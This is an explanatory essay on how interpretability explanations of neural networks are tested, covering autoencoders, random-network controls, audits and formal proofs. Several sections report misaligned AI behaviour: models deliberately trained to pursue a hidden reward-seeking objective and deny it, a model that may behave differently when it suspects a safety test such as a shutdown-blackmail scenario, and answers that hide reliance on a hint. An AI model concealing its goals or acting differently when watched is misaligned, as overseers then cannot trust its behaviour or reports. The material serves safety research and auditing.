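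They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first arrives at Texas and then at Austin. When researchers replaced the feature for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The claim about what the feature does implied a particular change in behaviour, so it could have failed this test.

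The results on deleted claims fit the argument. False claims helped reconstruction more when they were related to the subject, which we wouldn't expect if the reconstructor were sensitive to truth itself. True claims may help most simply because they tend to be closest to the subject. But the deleted claims were all about the input text. Nobody had deleted claims about the role of an activation, so we know from the argument that such claims can leave the score unchanged, though not how often they do.

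The most serious objection comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by editing an explanation. In the text about the carrot poem, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words too. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation at the line break. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

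In another experiment, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and used the difference in the same way, which made the model give odd numbers much more often. The edited words didn't refer to odd numbers, so the model wasn't just repeating a word the researchers had put in.

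Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection, but not that the NLA has found a belief about rewards. The added difference carries the content of the edit, and the model may respond to it as it would to a new instruction in the prompt. The edit might also have the same effect on a representation of the task or a tendency towards even numbers.

In both cases the evidence comes from the intervention, not from a high FVE. Another explanation with the same FVE might have failed the intervention test. The evidence about rewards is also fragile, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

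### Corroboration and repetition

Anthropic's researchers use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then test with other methods, rather than taking the score as proof that an explanation is correct. Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's text repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

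In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's result.

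These findings are credible because the training data and the attribution graph could have contradicted the NLA's explanations. They show that an NLA can be a good source of ideas, but a handful of confirmed cases can't show how often those ideas are wrong.

Where no such check is available, Anthropic's researchers recommend trusting themes that recur at several nearby words over details that appear only once. They compared explanations at the last ten words of a text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. But the recurrences don't independently confirm a claim, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and a single verbaliser describes them all, so a systematic misreading would recur too. The researchers tested the rule only on claims about the input, and it may work less well for claims about what the model is doing.

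### Changing the reward or the target model

Lek and colleagues try to improve the score. They point out that it does not reward some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a correct explanation narrows this to east or west. The reconstructor must give a single estimate, and its best estimate is the average of the possible directions. That average is zero with or without the explanation, so the explanation does not raise the verbaliser's score.

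An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation along with the text. For example, if the noisy version points between north and east, text that narrows the direction to east or west is enough to identify it as east. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor remove the noise.

With this reward, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 72% for Qwen, compared with 84% under ordinary training. It was 61% rather than 78% for a Gemma model, and 73% rather than 81% for Apertus, another open model. The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, but most claims still lacked support in the input. It isn't obvious why the new reward should favour true claims, since it still credits any text that helps to predict the activation. Lek and colleagues also relied on automated judges, and they say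 that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the effect they can attribute to the reward.

Dingeto changes the target model instead. During its training, he adds small linear classifiers and adjusts the model's weights so that the classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

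The benefit was smaller in Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Only 44% of the words that the new verbaliser named had occurred in the text, compared with 6% without the extra training. However, a separate probe could now check the verbaliser's claims, ranking a random true claim above a random false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary model.

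Dingeto then replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, choosing the falsehoods that lowered the reconstruction score least. These edits lowered it about 87% less than a random falsehood would. The probe still ranked true claims above the chosen falsehoods 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

This seems a sounder way to verify explanations, because the probe reads the activation and the verbaliser's wording cannot affect the result. But it covers only facts selected in advance, and the developer has to train it into the model and maintain it. Without the classifiers, most of the benefit vanished after a few hundred steps of further training. The probe also shows only what an activation contains. Swapping the activations hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the model may have stored the chosen facts without using them.

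### Whether the model suspects a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognises the test might behave better than usual without its output showing why. An NLA could be very valuable for detecting this, but its claims are particularly hard to check because nobody can look up what the model believed. Researchers can plant a hidden objective in a model to see whether an NLA helps to find it, but for a model in ordinary use they have no known answer to compare with the NLA's claims.

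One of Anthropic's tests examines whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not. In one run, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out whether such statements mean anything, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of the model's responses and had a language model read the explanations. They counted a conversation as test-aware if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. They then changed conditions that ought to affect the model's suspicion:

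- **Tests and real use.** The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the rate was 4% (2 of 50 conversations).
- **Steering.** The researchers computed the difference between the activations for a prompt saying that the model was undergoing testing and those for a matched prompt. Adding this difference raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
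- **Realistic wording.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made the compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were within the noise.

All three results went in the predicted direction. An NLA that mentioned tests at random would not have produced these results, so this NLA must be responding to something that differs between tests and ordinary use.

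That something may not be a belief, because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that records artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. Some of the explanations counted as test-aware only named the format, as in "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). The target model may have represented only the format, and the verbaliser, which was trained on text about the same benchmarks, may have added that this was a test. In reply to a similar worry, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser receives only one activation and so has little to draw inferences from. But recognising a well-known benchmark as a test takes little inference.

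The two flagged conversations from Claude Code were both about designing evaluations, so the model was probably right to represent testing as a topic. It could have done so without representing itself as being tested.

The steering results are harder to explain by the format of the prompts. When the researchers added the difference, the NLA may have just reported what they had put in. Subtracting the difference is more informative because it reduced mentions of testing that would otherwise have occurred. Those mentions must depend partly on something the model also represents when a prompt tells it that it is being tested. That something could still be the topic of testing rather than the model's conclusion that it is being tested.

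A rate of 20% also does not mean that the model is 20% sure it is in a test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress. With 50 explanations per conversation, a false alarm in about one explanation out of 1,200 would be enough to flag 4% of conversations. The measure can also miss awareness that is plainly there. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested in more conversations than the measure flagged, and even explanations taken right next to such a remark did not mention a test.

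Šekrst and Geld want each claim about what an activation does to predict a change in behaviour, which researchers can test by editing the claim and steering the model with the difference. For the blackmail test, one prediction might be that a model that refrains only because it suspects a test will blackmail more often once that suspicion is removed. An increase in blackmail would support the NLA's account, but if the model still refrained, the result would be ambiguous, because it might never have suspected a test, or it might have suspected one but been unwilling to blackmail anyone anyway.

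## Tests that a false explanation would fail

Researchers can't directly check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, so they can't count how often an NLA gets such things wrong. They can learn more about a method's errors by trying it on cases where they already know the answer. Even when they know only that a certain explanation is false, they can catch a method that reports it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

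In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted the emotional situations. A scanner records activity at thousands of places, and the analysis did not correct for how many would seem to respond by luck. If each of 10,000 places has a 0.1% chance of doing so, there will be about ten false responses.

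Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend a similar control for neural networks. It is a null model, in which the claimed mechanism cannot exist, such as the same network with random weights. The researcher applies one method to the trained network and to many random ones, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

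If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first when compared with 20 random networks. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. If one random network does as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 9.5%.

When the test was applied to BERT, a language model from Google, a simple probe at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But probes on 20 random versions of BERT did well enough that no layer of the trained model passed. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

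The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading, because the salmon's responses were due to chance, whereas a random network does contain information about the tone of a review. It turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. The null model shows only that the probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT has learned to represent tone.

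A researcher can also randomise just part of a network. Méloux and colleagues did this in an experiment on whether Pythia represents the locations of places. They kept the trained embeddings, the numbers the network starts with for each word, and randomised the layers after them. This tests whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random ones.

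The lesson of the salmon also applies to this test. BERT has twelve layers, so testing each one gives twelve chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by twelve. No result based on 20 random networks can meet that stricter limit, which requires at least 239.

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Since the list may have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model read texts that activate each feature and write a label for it. To score a label, they show a language model the label and texts with some words marked, and ask whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

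In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the features found in the random copies scored about as well as labels for those found in the trained models. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave a word new random numbers each time it occurred.

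That control suggests that the high scores can come from features for single words. A random network starts with the same numbers for "umbrella" each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and the label "responds to 'umbrella'" is true. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activate a feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual score does not measure this difference.

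The result also depends on the kind of data. Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from ones with random weights.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". Both short rules for GPT-2 small (drop the repeated name, or avoid the most recent one) would pass this test, because an untrained GPT-2 cannot do the task. Researchers need different sentences to tell the two rules apart.

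### New data that break a coincidence

Researchers usually interpret a neuron or feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can be misleading in BERT, where the same neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different one in another. Each collection covers only a small part of English, so a neuron that responds to something complicated can look simple in each.

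A later case concerns refusal, when a chat model declines a request. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kissane and others in which a refusal feature identified from chat conversations failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. One possible reason is that the feature stands for something narrower than refusal. Another is that the choice of texts shaped the features that the SAE found. Either way, someone monitoring the model with this feature would be wrong to trust its label outside chats.

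Testing on more chats would probably not have revealed the problem, for a reason Lee and colleagues illustrate with translation. In Spanish, "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine, even if the English sentence gives no hint. Suppose a neuron causes the masculine choice, and in the researcher's texts every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "This neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" then fit equally well, however many more sentences the researcher takes from the same source. Only the first explanation implies that the model is biased, because it means the model chooses the gender by profession. One sentence about a man who is not a doctor would help more in distinguishing the two explanations than a thousand held-out sentences about male doctors.

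After the failure on web text, one could rename the refusal feature "refusal in chats". The new label may well be right, but it needs to be tested on new data.

### Criteria fixed in advance

If researchers write down what counts as success before a test, others can see if they weaken their claim afterward. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for the explanation of a small transformer with about 104,000 weights. The network reads sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position, it reports the current symbol, the number of open brackets and whether the sequence is still valid.

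| What the bar compares | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Answers of the proposed algorithm and of the network | Average divergence below 0.0001 |
| Weights of the explained version and of the network | Squared difference below 0.001 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing one component's signal | Correlation above 0.99 |
| Predicted and measured losses from knocking out one component | Correlation above 0.99 |

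The network missed the first bar by a factor of 1.74. The algorithm always gives one definite answer, so the divergence measures how uncertain the network's answers are. To meet the bar, the network needed to give the right answer a typical probability of about 99.99%, but it gave about 99.98%. By ordinary standards the algorithm predicts the network extremely well, so without the bar McCann could have reported success.

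It passed the other three, but McCann notes that it did so trivially. The explained version is a tidied copy of the network with a role assigned to each part, so its weights match automatically. For the effects of single components, McCann had planned to use a common approximation, but its predictions correlated with the measurements at between −0.63 and 0.59 over five training runs. McCann then switched to a more exact method whose predictions are mathematically identical to the measurements, apart from small numerical errors, so the correlation had to be almost 1. Setting a threshold in advance achieves little if the researcher can still choose what to measure against it.

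The last three bars became real tests when McCann applied the explanation of one training run to other networks that had learned the same task. Predicted and measured effects now correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann suspected that separately trained networks hold the same information along different axes. An SAE from one run reconstructed another run's activations worse than guessing their average, even though 98% of the features that SAEs found in different runs matched by the usual measure of similarity. After a single rotation of the axes, the SAE reconstructed them almost as well as those of its own network, and the same happened with Pythia models. Lakatos would have counted this as progress, because McCann responded to the failure with a new prediction that came true.

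In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) also fixed the controls and decision rules in advance. Language models were given multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but when they had to explain their answers, they almost never mentioned the expert. Does a model still draw on the hint internally while it writes the explanation?

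In one model, a direction in activation space tracked which option the hint had named, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). In all three repetitions, shifting the activation along this direction affected the explanation more than shifting it along a random direction with matching geometry. A study with only this random control would have reported a success. Eftekharizadeh had also required a second control, a direction found by the same procedure after shuffling the labels, so it held no information about the hinted option. Shifting along this second direction produced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore had nothing to do with the hint, and the claim failed.

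Eftekharizadeh calls the result "not established", because the model might use the hint by a route the experiment did not test. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control shifts differed in size on that measure, which could explain the pass. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the size difference, and did not change the rule.

### Systems whose workings are known

Controls like these can show that the evidence for a claim is too weak. If somebody built the system and knows how it works, a researcher can also count how often a method gives the wrong answer.

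Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand down to the transistors. They treated three video games as its behaviours and removed transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Calling one of these the Donkey Kong transistor would be misleading, because it performs a basic operation that the game happens to need. The methods found real structure in the data but did not reveal how the processor works. Knocking out attention heads can mislead in the same way, because a head that one task needs may do something much more general.

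Tracr, a tool published in 2023, compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. That program is the correct explanation of the network, so researchers can check whether a method recovers it. However, compiled weights look rather different from trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, partly addresses this with networks that were each trained with interchange interventions until they carried out a chosen algorithm. The algorithm is therefore known, even though the weights come from training.

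Both involve small algorithms. Researchers also train a hidden objective into a model and let others look for it, to imitate the task of checking a large language model.

### An audit with and without NLAs

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 things that supposedly affect reward models' scores, such as chocolate in recipes (raises scores) and advice to see a doctor (lowers scores). Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while hiding that it did so.

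Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate this model with different sets of tools. A run counted as a success only if the final report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not if it just listed odd habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric. The researchers adjusted the rubric to match their own grades for 22 reports, then froze it. An earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to correct this. The change probably favours NLAs, although evidence from SAEs could benefit too.

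According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without NLAs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the NLA to the response. The NLA's text then described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

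NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the first stage, which contained the invented study. The agents limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than the agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages because they expected the cause to be there.

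SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the SAE and the NLA on general text without the invented documents. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the documents, but not with one trained without them. The SAE's labels were therefore not wrong, but they did not include the concept that the auditor needed.

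The NLA did not have this problem, because its verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit and so already had some knowledge of the documents. But the verbaliser might have recalled the Oxford study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge must have come from the audited model either way, but it would greatly weaken the evidence that the model had reward models in mind when it added the chocolate. One result suggests that the activation did play a part. NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and earlier work had also found no feature for reward-model bias in the later layers.

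Even with NLAs, at least 85% of the runs without training data failed, and NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The success rate also doesn't account for false alarms. An agent that reported a hidden objective in every model would do very well on this test, so it would help to know what the agents report about an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

### Whether planted mechanisms are too easy to find

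*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended such audits to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Most of these behaviours, such as excessive flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, have nothing to do with reward models. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and two methods to train the resulting models not to confess to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

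| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing raw text from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Chat, and answers whose first words are supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not look inside the model. SAEs again helped little, however the behaviour was planted. Ten guesses make it fairly easy to name a common behaviour such as flattery, so the differences between tools are more informative than the absolute success rates. But a low rate may also come from the agent rather than the tool. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but the agent used them too rarely, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

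Researchers planted all of these behaviours, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. AuditBench offers some support for this worry. In half of the models, the researchers planted the behaviour with 40,000 invented documents that describe it, and in the other half with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it. With the best tool, agents succeeded in 83 to 87% of runs on the models trained on documents. That tool helped only modestly on the models trained on demonstrations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also gone through the stronger training against confession. Minder and colleagues had already found in 2025 that simple interpretability techniques can reveal the content of such invented documents.

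The model with the Oxford study belongs to the easier kind, since it was given a plain-English description of its objective. An NLA may be especially good at finding an objective that already exists as a description, while a habit learned purely from rewards might have no such description anywhere. Anthropic calls the audit a "toy model of misalignment" and notes that in practice harmful training data may be very rare, or no particular data may be responsible for the problem.

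One reply is to vary how the behaviours are planted, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. This shows how much the results depend on the planting method, but not what they would be for behaviours that nobody planted. Some planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones, because developers do not normally train a model to resist questions about one specific habit.

A second reply treats planted behaviours as a minimum requirement, because a method that misses them is unlikely to find subtler ones. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the SAE results show that it can mislead. The SAE had no feature for reward-model bias because the idea was too rare in general text. A natural objective that affected thousands of everyday answers might be common enough for an SAE to pick up.

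Researchers can also look for natural problems they can confirm by other means, such as the badly translated training examples behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers. These cases avoid the objection, but there are few of them, and researchers tend to publish the ones that worked. For now, planted behaviours seem useful for comparing tools but unreliable for estimating how often an audit of an ordinary model would succeed.

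### A checklist for the repeated-name circuit

Results from different tests may not be comparable. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines that an auditor can apply to any explanation of this kind, similar to biologists' minimum reporting rules for certain gene experiments.

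Their first examples are general ones, such as running the method on null models and reporting negative cases. The table below shows several of them applied to Wang and colleagues' explanation of GPT-2 small, along with checks for preset criteria and known answers.

| Check | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim exact enough to fail? | It names 26 heads and gives each group a step in the algorithm | Yes |
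| Do controls score lower? | The copying heads pass on the input name over 95% of the time, average heads less than 20% | Yes for copying; the other steps need their own controls |
| Does it hold on new kinds of input? | The sentences came from 15 templates, and later work found systematic failures on some harmless inputs | Only within limits |
| Do interventions support it? | The circuit still does the task when the other heads are knocked out | Yes, with average values as replacements |
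| Does it survive other reasonable settings? | Mahale's combinations of settings gave different summaries 73.2% of the time | No, if the claim is that this is the only circuit |
| Did the researchers report failures? | Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit fails the strictest tests | Yes |
| Are there numerical criteria? | The standards for completeness and minimality speak of small and noticeable differences | An auditor should choose numbers before repeating the tests |
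| Does the search work on a known answer? | This needs a network built to solve the same task in a known way | Open |

An auditor who applied one further condition mechanically would make a mistake. Lan and colleagues express minimality as a requirement that removing any single part must make the circuit behave less like the network:

difference from the network without part k > difference from the network with part k

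If a copying head has a backup that takes over completely, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both count as superfluous under the condition. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality avoids this problem by letting the researcher remove the backup first. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and want auditors to treat guidelines as minimum requirements that experts can revise.

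The audit would support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues started with. On sentences from these templates, the 26 heads are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and the last of them copy the remaining name into the answer. An auditor would have to reject the claim that the earlier heads steer the last ones away from the other name by passing on the name itself, because the signal mostly carries that name's position.

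## Proofs as a check on explanations, and their limits

Even the narrower claim about GPT-2 small rests on a sample of sentences. A proof could cover all possible inputs, showing, for example, that a network gives the right answer on at least 95% of them. If the network is small enough, anyone can prove such a claim without understanding how the network works, by running it on every input. A good explanation should let someone prove nearly as strong a claim with far less computation, so the computation it saves is a measure of its quality.

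### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. The networks were trained from different random weights and, on average, were right on 99.92% of inputs.

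The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one makes the head attend to it about 3.4 times as strongly, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument that the program never overstates a network's accuracy, whatever its weights. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The record of the run is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

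The brute-force program tries all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover (10, 20, 50, 30), for example, it checks sequences such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). This works because, roughly, the head averages what it attends to, so a mixture of 10s and 20s can't pull the answer further from 50 than the worse of the two would alone.

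Some proofs are shorter still because they avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that the head's attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number it attends to. The program can then group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
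| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for adding up errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with a crude bound on one minor component | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

All five proofs are valid, but they prove guarantees about accuracy, not the explanation itself. A false explanation can make a guarantee weak here, but not false. Brute force gives the best guarantee without using any explanation, so a strong guarantee is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is also short. Even then, it supports only the parts of the explanation that the proof uses. The 95.3% proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, but it relies on little more than the general layout of the network, so it is hardly evidence that the head gives more weight to larger numbers.

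Comparing networks gives better evidence for that. Proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees for networks whose attention scores more closely followed a single scale of size.

### Why small errors add up

An explanation never matches a trained network's weights exactly. Researchers testing a circuit can replace the unexplained remainder with average values, but a proof has to allow for the most harmful values the remainder could take.

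Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 10,000 unexplained contributions could each change that lead by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 1, which is too little to change the answer. But someone who knows only their sizes has to allow for a total of 100, and so can't prove that the right answer stays ahead. The problem is worse when errors pass through several layers. Someone who knows only that each of twelve layers can at most triple an error has to allow for growth by a factor of 3¹², or about 531,000, even if no real error grows that much.

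Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. When they simplified the finished product, the error was small. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would fix this, but the point of the short proof was to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

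### Proofs that separate rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) applied the method to networks that two research groups had explained differently. Each network takes two ways of reordering five objects and should output the result of doing one after the other. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed and proposed an explanation that combines the two earlier ones.

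Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it compares the right answer's lead in the idealised network with the most by which the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is larger, the real network must give the right answer for that pair. By symmetry, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once.

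In tests on 100 networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. This advantage should grow with the number of possible reorderings. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did deviate from the explanation. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for every network.

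Intervention experiments had supported that earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. They conclude that proofs and interventions complement each other, because a proof that gives a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, while a failed intervention is good evidence against one.

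A weak guarantee is poor evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a program may make assumptions that are more pessimistic than necessary. The explanation that yielded a guarantee of 0% still included true observations about the neurons.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of claim, that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network for every image in a small region around a given one. A verification program bounds the largest possible difference between the two outputs when both receive the same image. The networks were small and did tasks such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs. Circuits chosen by testing sample images stayed within the allowed difference throughout the region in only 9.5 to 46.5% of cases, depending on the task. Circuits certified by the program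 always stay within it, and they were only slightly larger. But finding a certified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for one chosen by testing samples.

### Certified bounds for parts of language models

Explanations of language models often describe a substitute for part of the model, which Ladner and Althoff (2026) call an interpretable replacement network in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. SAEs are one kind of replacement network. Transcoders are another, and they use a similar list of features to reproduce the output of a block between the attention layers. Researchers read the explanation from the few active features.

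Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these features are in five small open models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B. They rephrased sentences from Wikipedia and recorded the activations at one word. For each sentence, they formed a box containing every activation whose coordinates lie between the lowest and highest recorded values. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original ones.

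Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. When the rephrasings replaced only one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement. At those values, the lists shared about 8 to 16 of their 20 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, or about 2 to 11 shared features.

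In one example, the prompt was a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" had biological labels, but those four were no longer among the eight strongest at the point the search found. A safety monitor that looked for those features would have missed the request.

However, a point in the box need not be the activation of any real sentence. The example relies on replacements such as "somebody" for "someone", but the researchers don't show that this swap alone removes the biological features. Some changes in the features may also be correct. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the underlying model's next-word prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful explanation should reflect such a change.

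The certified bound, δ, guarantees that at every point in the box, each coordinate of the replacement's output is within δ of the original's. To find δ, a program passes the whole box through the network and encloses the result of each step in a simple shape that is slightly too large. The bound therefore always holds, but it can be much larger than the true maximum difference. Searching the box for points where the outputs differ a lot gives a lower limit, so the true maximum lies between that limit and δ.

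For the SAE at layer 1 of Llama, with one-word changes, the search typically found a difference of 0.055, and the certified bound was 0.225. With fully rephrased sentences, the difference was 0.187 and the bound was 1.935, so the bound may be up to about ten times too large. The bound also grows quickly with the size of the box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the typical bound was 11 when each coordinate could vary by 0.01 in either direction, and 51,200 when it could vary by 0.5.

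Each bound covers one layer, one word and one box. Certifying a whole model would require the output of each layer to fit inside the box assumed for the next. The current boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

Retraining the SAE at that layer to keep the bound small reduced the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were then certain to stay among the top 20. Ladner and Althoff write that retraining restores an interpretation that safety auditors can act on. That claim seems premature. A small δ would show that the replacement reproduces the model's numbers, but the labels on its features could still be wrong.

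### Finding the smallest circuit

Verification programs will probably get faster, but some of the difficulty comes from the problem itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the task of finding circuits are intractable, even for simple networks. Assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists accept, no method can solve every case of these versions in a reasonable time as networks grow.

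A toy network described by Hadad and colleagues shows why removing unnecessary parts one by one doesn't always lead to the smallest circuit. It has two inputs, x and y, and combines the values of six parts with XOR:

- Part 1 gives y.
- Parts 2 and 3 both give x.
- Parts 4 and 5 both give x XOR y.
- Part 6 always gives 0.

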